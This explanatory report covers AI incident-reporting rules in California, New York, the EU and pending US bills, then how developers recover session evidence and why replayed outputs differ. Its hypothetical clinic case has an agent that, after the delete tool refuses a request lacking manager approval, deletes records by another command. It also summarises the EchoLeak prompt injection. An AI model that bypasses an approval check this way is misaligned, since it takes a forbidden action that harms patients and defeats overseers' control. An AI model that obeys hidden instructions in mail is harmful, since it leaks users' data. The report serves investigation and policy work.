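# What an AI developer can know in the first days after a model incident

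## What the first report must say, and when it is due

A model incident is an event in which an AI model's output or action caused harm, nearly did, or departed seriously from what its developer intended. Rules requiring developers, the companies that train models, to report such events are new. California enacted one in September 2025 and New York in December. Illinois has since passed a law that also covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, a July 2025 code of practice sets reporting deadlines for developers of the most capable models. Legislators want early reports so that authorities can act while a danger lasts. A developer's first report to an authority may therefore be due while engineers are still working out what happened.

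Suppose a software company sells medical clinics an AI agent for keeping patient records. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by operating other programs as well as writing text. The software company is the deployer, the organisation that runs a model in its own product. It did not train the model, and pays a separate developer for access. On Monday 1 March 2027 a receptionist at one clinic types, "Remove the duplicate patient records." The agent deletes 1,900 records, of which only about 400 were duplicates. The clinic restores the rest from a week-old backup, so it loses what staff entered since then, including a note of one patient's allergy to penicillin. On Wednesday a doctor prescribes penicillin to that patient, who ends up in hospital.

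### The parts that could have failed

Six parts of the system lie between the receptionist's sentence and the missing records, and a fault in any of them could have caused the same loss.

The user is the person who gives the model its task, in this case the receptionist. The request was ambiguous because two records under one name may be a typing error or may belong to a father and son.

Before that sentence arrived, the model had received a system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before a user's first message. The deployer wrote this prompt, and an early version might have told the agent to ask for confirmation before deleting more than twenty records. An employee might then have cut that line in February while shortening the prompt.

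The scaffold is the software around a model that assembles its input, manages its memory, calls its tools and acts on its output. Each time the model runs, it works from the text the scaffold gives it. When a session grows longer than the model can take in, many scaffolds replace the earlier part with a summary. If the receptionist had explained that morning that relatives at this clinic often share a name, and the summary left this out, the model no longer had that information.

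The assembled input then goes to the model weights. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. A failure here means that the input contained everything necessary and the model still produced the wrong action. For instance, training might have left it too ready to finish a task without asking a question first.

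The serving infrastructure is the hardware and software that runs a model's weights. It includes the processors, the programs that load the weights and perform the arithmetic, and the routing that sends each request to one of many machines. A routing error can send a request to an outdated or badly configured copy of the model. A bug in the arithmetic can distort the model's output even when nothing is wrong with the weights.

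Tools are programs a model can call, such as a database search or a delete command. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the scaffold passes it to the tool, and the tool's result goes back into the model's input. If the search tool matched records on surname alone and returned 1,900 rows labelled "duplicates", the agent deleted exactly the rows the tool had identified as duplicates.

Several of these faults could also have combined. The search tool's error would have done no damage if the confirmation line had still been in the system prompt. The developer controls the weights and, in this case, the serving infrastructure, while the deployer wrote the system prompt and built the scaffold and the tools. The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) recognises that a developer's risk assessment should cover the system architecture, the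 other software around a model and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the developer can reasonably foresee them. But the model's developer must report an incident, even though it may have built only part of the system that failed.

### Four items in New York and California

New York's rule, section 1422 of the state's General Business Law, is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both it and SB 53 apply to frontier developers, meaning any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

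California's SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) require the developer to report the same four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it counts as a "critical safety incident", a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use, meaning use of the model inside the developer's organisation. Neither state requires a cause, a count of the people affected or the version of the model.

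California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while New York gives them 72 hours from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and direct the developer to report to an authority suited to the danger, such as the police. The 24-hour deadline could apply in the clinic's case if the same agent had damaged records at other clinics and doctors there were still prescribing from them.

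Much depends on what counts as a critical safety incident. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, finds the two states' definitions identical. In SB 53 the term covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds;
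- loss of control of a frontier model, where it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The deletion at the clinic would not qualify by itself. Even with a patient in hospital, it could plausibly qualify only as a loss of control, which SB 53 does not define. The agent was arguably under control throughout if it deleted what a faulty search tool had labelled as duplicates, but arguably not if it worked around a block on the deletion. A developer therefore has to know something about the cause of an incident before it can explain why the incident qualifies, even though neither state requires a statement of cause.

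Both states expect that early reports will need correcting. A developer that learns more after filing "may file an amended report" but does not have to. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception would presumably protect an honest early mistake about catastrophic risk in a first report, but it would be less help to a developer that stated a guess as a finding. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California, and Gluck notes that New York can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations.

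California reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which runs a confidential portal for them. Members of the public can use it too, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains, so the state may hear of an incident from a clinic before it hears from the developer. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers and will oversee incident reports, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. The public will instead see an annual summary with the names removed, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

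### Nine items in the European code

The European list is longer. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable models on the market) to notify the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities of serious incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Code of Practice specifies what those reports should contain and when they are due. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool, but the Commission has confirmed that developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting rules.

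Measure 9.2 of that chapter lists nine items:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations;
2. the harm, and the victim or the group affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident, directly or indirectly;
4. the model involved;
5. a description of the material available on the model's part in the incident;
6. what the developer has done or means to do in response;
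7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented;
9. any patterns from the developer's monitoring of the model since release that may have a connection with the incident, such as data on near misses.

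Measure 9.3 requires the first seven in an initial report, and the deadline depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The patient's hospital stay would probably put the clinic's case in the 15-day group. The deletion might belong there even without the hospital stay, if losing the records amounted to serious harm to property. A case far below California's threshold can therefore be reportable in Europe.

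The developer can leave the root cause analysis and the patterns for a later report. While an incident remains unresolved, the developer must update its report at least every four weeks with what it has learned. A final report with all nine items is due within 60 days of resolution. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken steps to put right the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The developer can therefore investigate for months without breaching the code, as long as it keeps updating its report on time.

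Some of the seven early items are harder to provide than they look. In the clinic's case, the chain of events runs from the receptionist's request through the search result, the delete command, the old backup and the missing allergy note to the prescription. A developer could describe that chain without knowing why the agent issued the command, which is a matter for the root cause analysis. But it could not do so from its own records, because the backup belongs to the clinic and the search tool to the deployer. To name the model, the developer also has to establish which version handled the receptionist's request. Samwald and colleagues explain in their glossary that one model may exist in many versions, with different fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), tools or safeguards, and that "model" refers to whichever version is relevant.

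A European first report can be incomplete and still comply, as long as developers report to the best of their knowledge and record in the report any item they lack. The two American states have no equivalent instruction, but they require only four items, so there is less to leave blank.

### Two bills in Congress

Federal law may still change the American requirements. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) on 25 June 2026, according to GovInfo's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows it with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no amendments as of July. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The House referred it to committee the same day, the last action that LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists.

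Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to report after they know, or reasonably believe, that "reportable activity" has occurred. The term covers dangerous capabilities, some near misses, and behaviour that suggests a model is trying to evade oversight, get round safeguards or obtain access it should not have. Most of this is reportable even if no one is injured. The report would cover the event, the date the developer discovered it (not the date it happened), any known or suspected causes, and the implications for national security or public safety. Developers would have to provide these details only "to the extent known at the time of submission", with supplements to follow. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers the Act covers, and could set a deadline shorter than seven days.

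The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to New York's law. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The report would contain much the same four items as the states require, and the Commerce Department could add more by regulation. The bill differs more in how it defines an incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count whether or not anyone was hurt, so three of the four triggers would require no harm, compared with one of four in SB 53. If the agent at the clinic did escape control, the developer would have to report the deletion even if the patient had been fine.

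The bills also treat state law differently. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing duties, but it seems fairly clear that the sponsors intend it to. Moran's bill contains no general preemption clause. It would stop federal, state and local governments from using the contents of a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty.

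Even without preemption, a federal report might replace a state one. California and New York both allow their agencies to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule if its standards are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. On timing alone, a 72-hour federal deadline could satisfy both states, while a seven-day deadline could satisfy California but probably not New York.

### When each clock starts

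Each of these periods begins when the developer learns something about the incident, not when the incident happens, and the rules differ on what that something is. Suppose the clinic's case fell under all of these rules and the facts reached the developer in stages.

On Friday 5 March the deployer writes to the developer's support desk to report that its assistant has deleted a clinic's records and that a patient is in hospital as a result. On Tuesday 9 March an engineer at the developer opens the transcript, which records the session's inputs, tool calls and outputs in order. It shows that the delete tool rejected the agent's first request because the request lacked a manager's approval, and that the agent then removed the records with a different command. On Friday 12 March a review committee decides that this was a loss of control that caused bodily injury.

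In Europe, the period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm is enough, and the developer does not need proof. The deployer's message probably meets that test, so the 15 days would begin on 5 March.

New York's test concerns the event's legal category as well as the event itself. On 5 March the developer knew about an injury but had no facts pointing to a loss of control. The transcript provided those facts on 9 March, so the 72 hours end on 12 March, the day the committee meets. Section 1422 also mentions 72 hours from a determination, which would give the developer until 15 March. Relying on that reading would be unwise because it would leave the reasonable-belief clause with almost no effect.

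California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but does not define discovery. A cautious developer would count from the transcript. A developer that wanted more time could argue that discovery came only when its committee concluded that the event was a critical safety incident.

| Rule | What starts the period | Start in the clinic's case | First report due |
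|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, serious harm to health | Awareness of the model's involvement | 5 March | 20 March |
| New York, section 1422 | Determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 9 March | 12 March |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of the critical safety incident | 9 or 12 March | 24 or 27 March |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (pending) | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 9 March | 16 March |
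| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 9 March | 12 March |

The European reporting period starts first in this case, but the New York report is due eight days before the European one. A developer that operates in both places would have to submit its account to New York after three days with the transcript, and its later reports would have to match or correct that account.

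The European deadline can also change after the period has begun. If the patient died on 17 March, the deadline would fall from 15 days to ten, and on a literal reading the ten days, counted from 5 March, would already have passed. Measure 9.3 allows for "exceptional circumstances", which might cover this, but it has no rule for harm that worsens.

Every reporting period depends on what the developer learns, so a late discovery does not shorten it. If the deployer had waited until May to write, the developer would still have had its full 72 hours or 15 days, but it would have been looking for traces of a session two months old. Samwald and colleagues warn that by the time a developer becomes aware of a serious incident, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

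## Recovering the conversation, the memory and the environment

Running a model does not change its weights, so the model holds no trace of a session once it ends. An investigator has to rebuild the session from copies of the model's inputs and outputs, and from the systems that its tools read or altered. Different organisations may hold these copies, and many delete old data on a schedule.

### What a complete record contains

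A model reads text as tokens, short chunks that each have a number. A complete record of the clinic's session would include the exact tokens the model received each time it ran, and the version of the system prompt they contained. It would identify the model and the build of the serving software, and give the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each new token is. It would also include every document the scaffold fetched, the tool calls and their results, and any reasoning the model wrote before it answered. Finally, it would include the agent's memory (notes that a scaffold saves in one session and adds to the input of later ones) and the state of outside systems, here the clinic's database. Both keep changing after the event, so the record should include them as they were at the time.

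| Item | Who usually holds it | How long it usually lasts | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Deployer; developer or cloud provider if they retain requests | Up to 30 days at the developer, if at all; the deployer sets its own period | Scheduled deletion, or a contract that forbids storage |
| System prompt version | Deployer | As long as the deployer keeps old versions | Someone edits the prompt without saving the old text |
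| Model and build identifiers | Developer or cloud provider | No standard period | The log gives a product name but no version |
| Sampling settings | Deployer; developer receives them with the request | As long as the request | The deployer relied on defaults that later changed |
| Retrieved documents | Deployer, or the owner of the website | Until the owner edits them | The log holds a link without the text |
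| Stored memory | Deployer or user; developer in its own apps | Until the next write | Later sessions overwrite it |
| Tool calls and results | Deployer and the tool's owner | The deployer's choice; up to 30 days for some tools that developers host | The log omits the arguments or the result |
| Reasoning text | Developer; deployers sometimes receive only a summary | As long as the output | The scaffold discards it |
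| State of outside systems | Their owners, here the clinic | Until the next change, or the oldest backup | Ordinary use, or the repair itself |

The exact input is the most useful of these to recover. The model keeps nothing between calls, so a scaffold usually resends the whole conversation with each request. The last request of a session therefore contains the system prompt, the user's messages and most of the tool results, except anything the scaffold has replaced with a summary. A developer that still has that request can reconstruct much of the session even if the deployer kept nothing.

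In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) based their own list of useful evidence on the possible causes of an incident. They group these causes into system factors, such as training or the scaffold; contextual factors, such as an ambiguous task or a faulty tool; and "cognitive errors", which are visible slips such as overlooking an input. They stress that the last term does not imply a human-like mind. By their account, a user's prompts help identify only contextual factors and the scaffold's logs only system factors, while the model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three. They acknowledge that reasoning text does not always reflect how the model arrived at its output.

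They also say an incident report should give the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings such as the random seed, basic facts about each tool, and logs with private information removed. Developers and deployers should keep the complete logs, the history of changes to the system, and the state of each tool before and after use, and give them to investigators on request.

EchoLeak was a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the scaffold had not filtered out the malicious text, but they couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request or had recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs and the reasoning text, which the advisories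 left out.

Even a log that mentions every action may not be enough for an auditor to tell what happened. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned.

### How long developers keep the text

Deployers mostly reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. Some of its services also store conversations until the customer deletes them. But files on the temporary machines where its models run code disappear when those machines expire.

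How long Anthropic retains prompts and outputs depends on the model. According to its *API and data retention*, the company does not retain them by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 up to the 5.2 versions. A help article, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, promises API users deletion within 30 days, without distinguishing between models. It is safest to assume that the text of an ordinary request to an older model may be deleted immediately.

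Anthropic wrote the 30-day rule, which took effect on 9 June 2026, to address misuse, and any help it gives incident investigators is incidental. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so the company needs stored data to connect them. The text of the clinic's session on 1 March would survive until about 31 March, so it would still be available if the deployer wrote to Anthropic on 5 March but not if it wrote in May. Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, but systems that look for misuse are unlikely to flag a receptionist's request to remove duplicates.

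Some customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check traffic for misuse. It might know that a classifier had not flagged the clinic's session, but have none of the session's text. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer retention where incidents would be more severe, such as when an agent handles financial decisions. Medical records seem an obvious further case, but healthcare companies also have some of the strongest reasons to refuse storage.

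In 2026 both companies began offering a compromise. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, automated systems check data for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. The data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers. For an investigator this is better than zero retention because a record exists, but the developer, which has its own reporting deadline to meet, needs the customer's cooperation to read it.

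Privacy terms can also prevent a developer's staff from reading logs that the developer does hold. For some customers, OpenAI stores encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. It is unclear whether a duty to report an incident counts as a legal requirement to read the logs. A developer would do well to settle this with its lawyers before an incident, because settling it afterwards could easily use up a 72-hour reporting deadline.

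When a deployer uses a model through a cloud provider, the developer has to make another request, to that provider. With Claude on Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon processes the data, and any retained text stays in Amazon's environment. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (2025), Vikram Singh, a moderator at Microsoft, described a similar arrangement for OpenAI's models on Azure, in which Microsoft keeps prompts for up to 30 days and OpenAI has no access to them.

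Users can delete a consumer chat, which removes it from their history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days. If the user has allowed training on their chats, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, but it would be hard to match that copy to a particular incident without the user's identity.

The customer's records sometimes go back the furthest. By default, Anthropic's compliance service for organisations stores transcripts from apps such as Claude Code for six years when the apps run on employees' own machines. OpenAI gives enterprise customers access to logs from their ChatGPT workspaces. A developer that has deleted its own copy should therefore ask the customer's compliance department as well as the customer's engineers.

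### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring and some medical devices, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, to keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) places a matching duty on deployers, also with a six-month minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute's summary.

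These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to start them on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They would not have helped the clinic in March 2027, and an agent that tidies patient records might not count as high-risk even after those dates.

The Act also leaves the content of the logs fairly open. The European Commission's text of *Article 12* lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the database the system searched. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered input from 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. They point out that the Act names no fields for tool calls, memory writes or the delegation of work between agents. They also warn that six months may be too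 short when an attacker compromises an agent in small steps.

The AI Office can now order a company to retain data, but only for certain systems, mainly those where one provider developed both the model and the product around it. The clinic's agent falls outside that group because the deployer built it on another company's model. An order also cannot bring back data the company has already deleted.

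### Reconstructing the session in order

An investigation should start by preserving evidence, before anyone knows which of it will matter. The developer should suspend automatic deletion for the affected account and ask the deployer, any cloud provider and the clinic to do the same. It should also ask them to copy the database and the agent's memory before repairing anything, because repairs destroy evidence. When the clinic restored its records from backup, it probably overwrote the database as the agent had left it.

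The copies need protection against later editing. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale that runs from those anyone can alter unnoticed, to those that only accept new entries, to those with a digital signature that an outsider can check. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. Comparing hashes is an easy way to show that a copy made on Friday is still the same the following month.

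The next step is to find the session. A receptionist remembers a time and the approximate wording, while logs usually index sessions by long identifiers. Some products let users send the identifier with a complaint. Otherwise an engineer searches by account and time, allowing for differences between machines' clocks, a difficulty that Pustozerova and colleagues also raise. Engineers can search the text itself, as Anthropic has done with its own stored transcripts, only if the text survives and staff are allowed to read it.

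The engineer can then rebuild the context, which is all the input the model had when it issued the delete command. If the developer still has the request, the engineer mostly just needs to read it. Otherwise, the engineer has to assemble the input from the deployer's system prompt, the messages, the search results and the memory. Developers charge by the token, so the engineer can check the rebuilt input against the bill. If the rebuilt input is 3,000 tokens shorter than the billed input, something is missing.

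Memory is the hardest part to assemble. Suppose the agent's memory contained the note "this clinic approves bulk deletions" on 1 March, and a session on 3 March replaced it. Anyone who opened the memory on 9 March would find nothing odd. A saved session may not help, because it can contain pointers to memory entries without their text. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, lists "memory references" among the contents of a saved session, and a reference leads to whatever the entry contains now. With Anthropic's memory tool, the notes are stored on the deployer's side, so only the deployer can have kept old versions.

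An engineer can reconstruct the memory by taking an old backup and applying each logged write up to the moment of the incident. This is one reason Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to document memory reads and writes. If the request sent to the model survives, it is simpler to look for the notes there, because a note could influence the model only if the scaffold had put it into the input.

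The investigator also needs to restore the environment. For a web page, they look for an archived copy from the right day. For a database, they restore the latest backup from before the incident and replay the changes logged between then and the incident. The clinic's backup was a week old, so without a log of changes nobody can recreate the database as it stood that Monday morning. Any tool that deletes or sends things should run only against a copy. Even with the context and the environment fully restored, the model may give a different output when it runs again.

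Finally, the investigator records whether each item comes from a log, was inferred or is missing. For instance, the agent's delete tool required a manager's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, Nian and colleagues would call compliance "undecidable", however many other events the log contains. An empty field is also ambiguous, because either nobody approved the deletion or nobody recorded the approval.

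The agent's own explanation cannot fill such a gap. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of how investigators use agent logs, treats an explanation as a record of what the agent said and requires each finding to be traceable to preserved evidence. By that standard, a guess that a developer reports without such evidence is unsupported at the time, even if it later proves right.

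### Open-weight models on other people's machines

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware. The developer doesn't receive their requests, so it has no logs to preserve. The person running the model may not have kept logs either, may have trained the weights further, and may be impossible to find. Article 19 would make little difference, since the logs are not under the developer's control.

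One advantage of a downloaded model is that an investigator can run exactly the same weights years later if the user kept the file and the settings. By then, a company may have updated or retired a model that it hosts.

Agent software on a user's computer can cause similar problems even when the model is not open-weight. *OpenClaw*, a popular open-source personal assistant, acts on the user's machine while the model may run in the cloud, so the evidence is split between the machine and the cloud. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the program, identifies the central problem as separating what the agent did from what the user "requested, knew, or intended". Files on the computer may show that something was deleted without showing whether the user or the agent was responsible.

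### Recording sessions for replay

Most of these difficulties would shrink if software recorded sessions properly, and several groups published tools for this in 2026. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a "black-box recorder" for agents that captures network traffic and seals the records to reveal tampering. Agentao's design calls for logging every permission decision, including refusals. Such a log would be useful in the clinic case, where the agent's first attempt at deletion failed and its second succeeded.

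*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) goes furthest towards making a recorded incident usable. Its software saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. A full replay returns the recorded output at each of these points, so the run repeats exactly without calling the model. In a "cut-point" replay, the engineer runs chosen points live with new code and uses the recorded outputs for the rest. At the clinic, an engineer could feed the recorded delete command to a repaired delete tool to see whether the tool now blocks it.

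The researchers tried this on six small incidents, including an oversized refund and the deletion of a production file. In all six, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code, and 20 full replays were identical. But the model was a simulated stand-in with fixed outputs, each incident had only three steps, and the researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together. The results show that the mechanism works, but give little indication of how often it would work on a long session from a real product.

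A more basic limit is that Chronicle records what a tool received and returned, so a replay is faithful only if the output depended entirely on the input. Chawla and Koul name clocks and databases as exceptions. Almost every useful agent has a tool that falls under these exceptions, such as a search tool that reads a live database.

Replaying stored outputs also differs from running the model again. In *PACE* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' use of tools, normal replay treats the model's outputs as stored inputs, while "live" replay calls the model again and counts as a non-deterministic replication. The accompanying record lists separate revisions for the model, the scaffold and the data, along with an identifier for the software environment, most of which would be missing from a report that named only the model.

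Delay and storage do not seem to be the main obstacles to keeping these records. Chronicle added a median of 23 microseconds to each step and stored at most 1.44 kilobytes. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a different system that checks each tool call and signs the record, compared with one second or more for a typical model response.

Privacy is the harder constraint, because a full recording copies everything the agent saw. Chronicle removes sensitive values before it writes anything to disk, which is sensible but can also remove evidence. At the clinic, it could remove the names and dates of birth that would show that two "duplicates" were a father and his son.

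Responsibility for recording is also still unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agent developers build logging that covers inputs, tool calls and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and that deployers configure it and protect it from tampering. When agents from different organisations work together, it recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating them keep the records coherent.

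### The clinic's case, with full logs and with a screenshot

The developer begins its reconstruction on Tuesday 9 March. In the first scenario, the deployer used a model with 30-day retention and a scaffold that recorded every tool call in full.

The clinic supplies its account name and a time, about 10:40 on 1 March, and an engineer finds the session within an hour or so. The last request contains the system prompt. The deployer's version history shows that in February an employee cut the line about confirming large deletions. The tool log shows the search results, the refused delete request and the second command, which succeeded. By the evening the developer can name the model version and describe each step from the receptionist's sentence to the missing records. It still cannot recreate the database as it was that morning, and it does not know why the model issued the second command.

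Now suppose the deployer had a zero-retention contract and logged no tool calls, but the receptionist took a screenshot. It shows the product's name, the time, the request to remove duplicates and the agent's reply that it had removed 1,900 records. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an interaction log, which captures what a person can see on the screen, from a runtime trace, which captures the tool calls behind it. The screenshot is a fragment of an interaction log and is easy to edit.

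The developer can still confirm how many records disappeared by comparing the backup with whatever the clinic kept of the damaged database. Billing data may show which model the deployer's account was using at 10:40, and if the deployer kept old versions of its system prompt, it can say which one was live that day. But the screenshot doesn't show that the delete tool refused the first request. The best remaining source is the database's own log, if the clinic had one switched on, because it might list the commands received from the agent's account.

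The available records also affect when New York's 72-hour reporting period starts. With full logs, it starts on 9 March. With only the screenshot, the developer has no facts that suggest a loss of control, so the period has arguably not started. If the deployer keeps poor logs, the developer may therefore not have to report to New York, at least until someone reads the database log.

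## Why the same input gives different outputs

Suppose the developer recovers a complete record of the clinic's session. An engineer sends the same input to the same model, and this time the agent asks which records to remove instead of deleting 1,900 of them. The record may still be accurate, because most hosted models are nondeterministic, meaning the same input to the same system can give different outputs. Nondeterminism has several separate causes.

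### Random choice and temperature

A model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A program called the sampler then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the input, and the model runs again. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has score *zᵢ* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

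*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Suppose the agent at the clinic is choosing between only two tokens, one that begins a delete command (score 2) and one that begins a question (score 1). At temperature 1 the agent starts deleting 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it starts deleting 88% of the time. At temperature 0 the sampler always picks the token with the highest score.

Replaying the session at temperature 0 to remove randomness can change the behaviour under investigation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks. With one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at 0.

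Developers can't always change the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. A logged temperature can also be misleading. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes a cloud service for Gemini 3 Pro that gave identical action sequences in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, until the researchers also changed a second sampling setting.

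### Rounding and the order of addition

Even at temperature 0, the scores can vary slightly because computers round, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so adding 1 rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 rounds down to 1 again.

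Differences this small usually have no visible effect, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which a model answered the same question differently in two runs. In one run, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. At temperature 0, the two answers differed from that word on.

Rounding makes outputs vary only if something changes the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from an AI company, reports that the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives an identical result 1,000 times in a row.

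### Server load

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of addition changes mainly with the number of other requests on the server. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most models. With a large batch, a kernel can give each GPU core its own requests, and the core adds up the numbers for those requests from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts. No information passes between users, but the number of people using the model at 10:40 on a Monday can still affect the rounding in the clinic's request.

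To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where the model gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

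In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server answering 1,319 school maths problems. The response text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for another, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16 respectively. Overall accuracy changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points. A developer that watched only average performance would see almost no change, even though some users received different answers.

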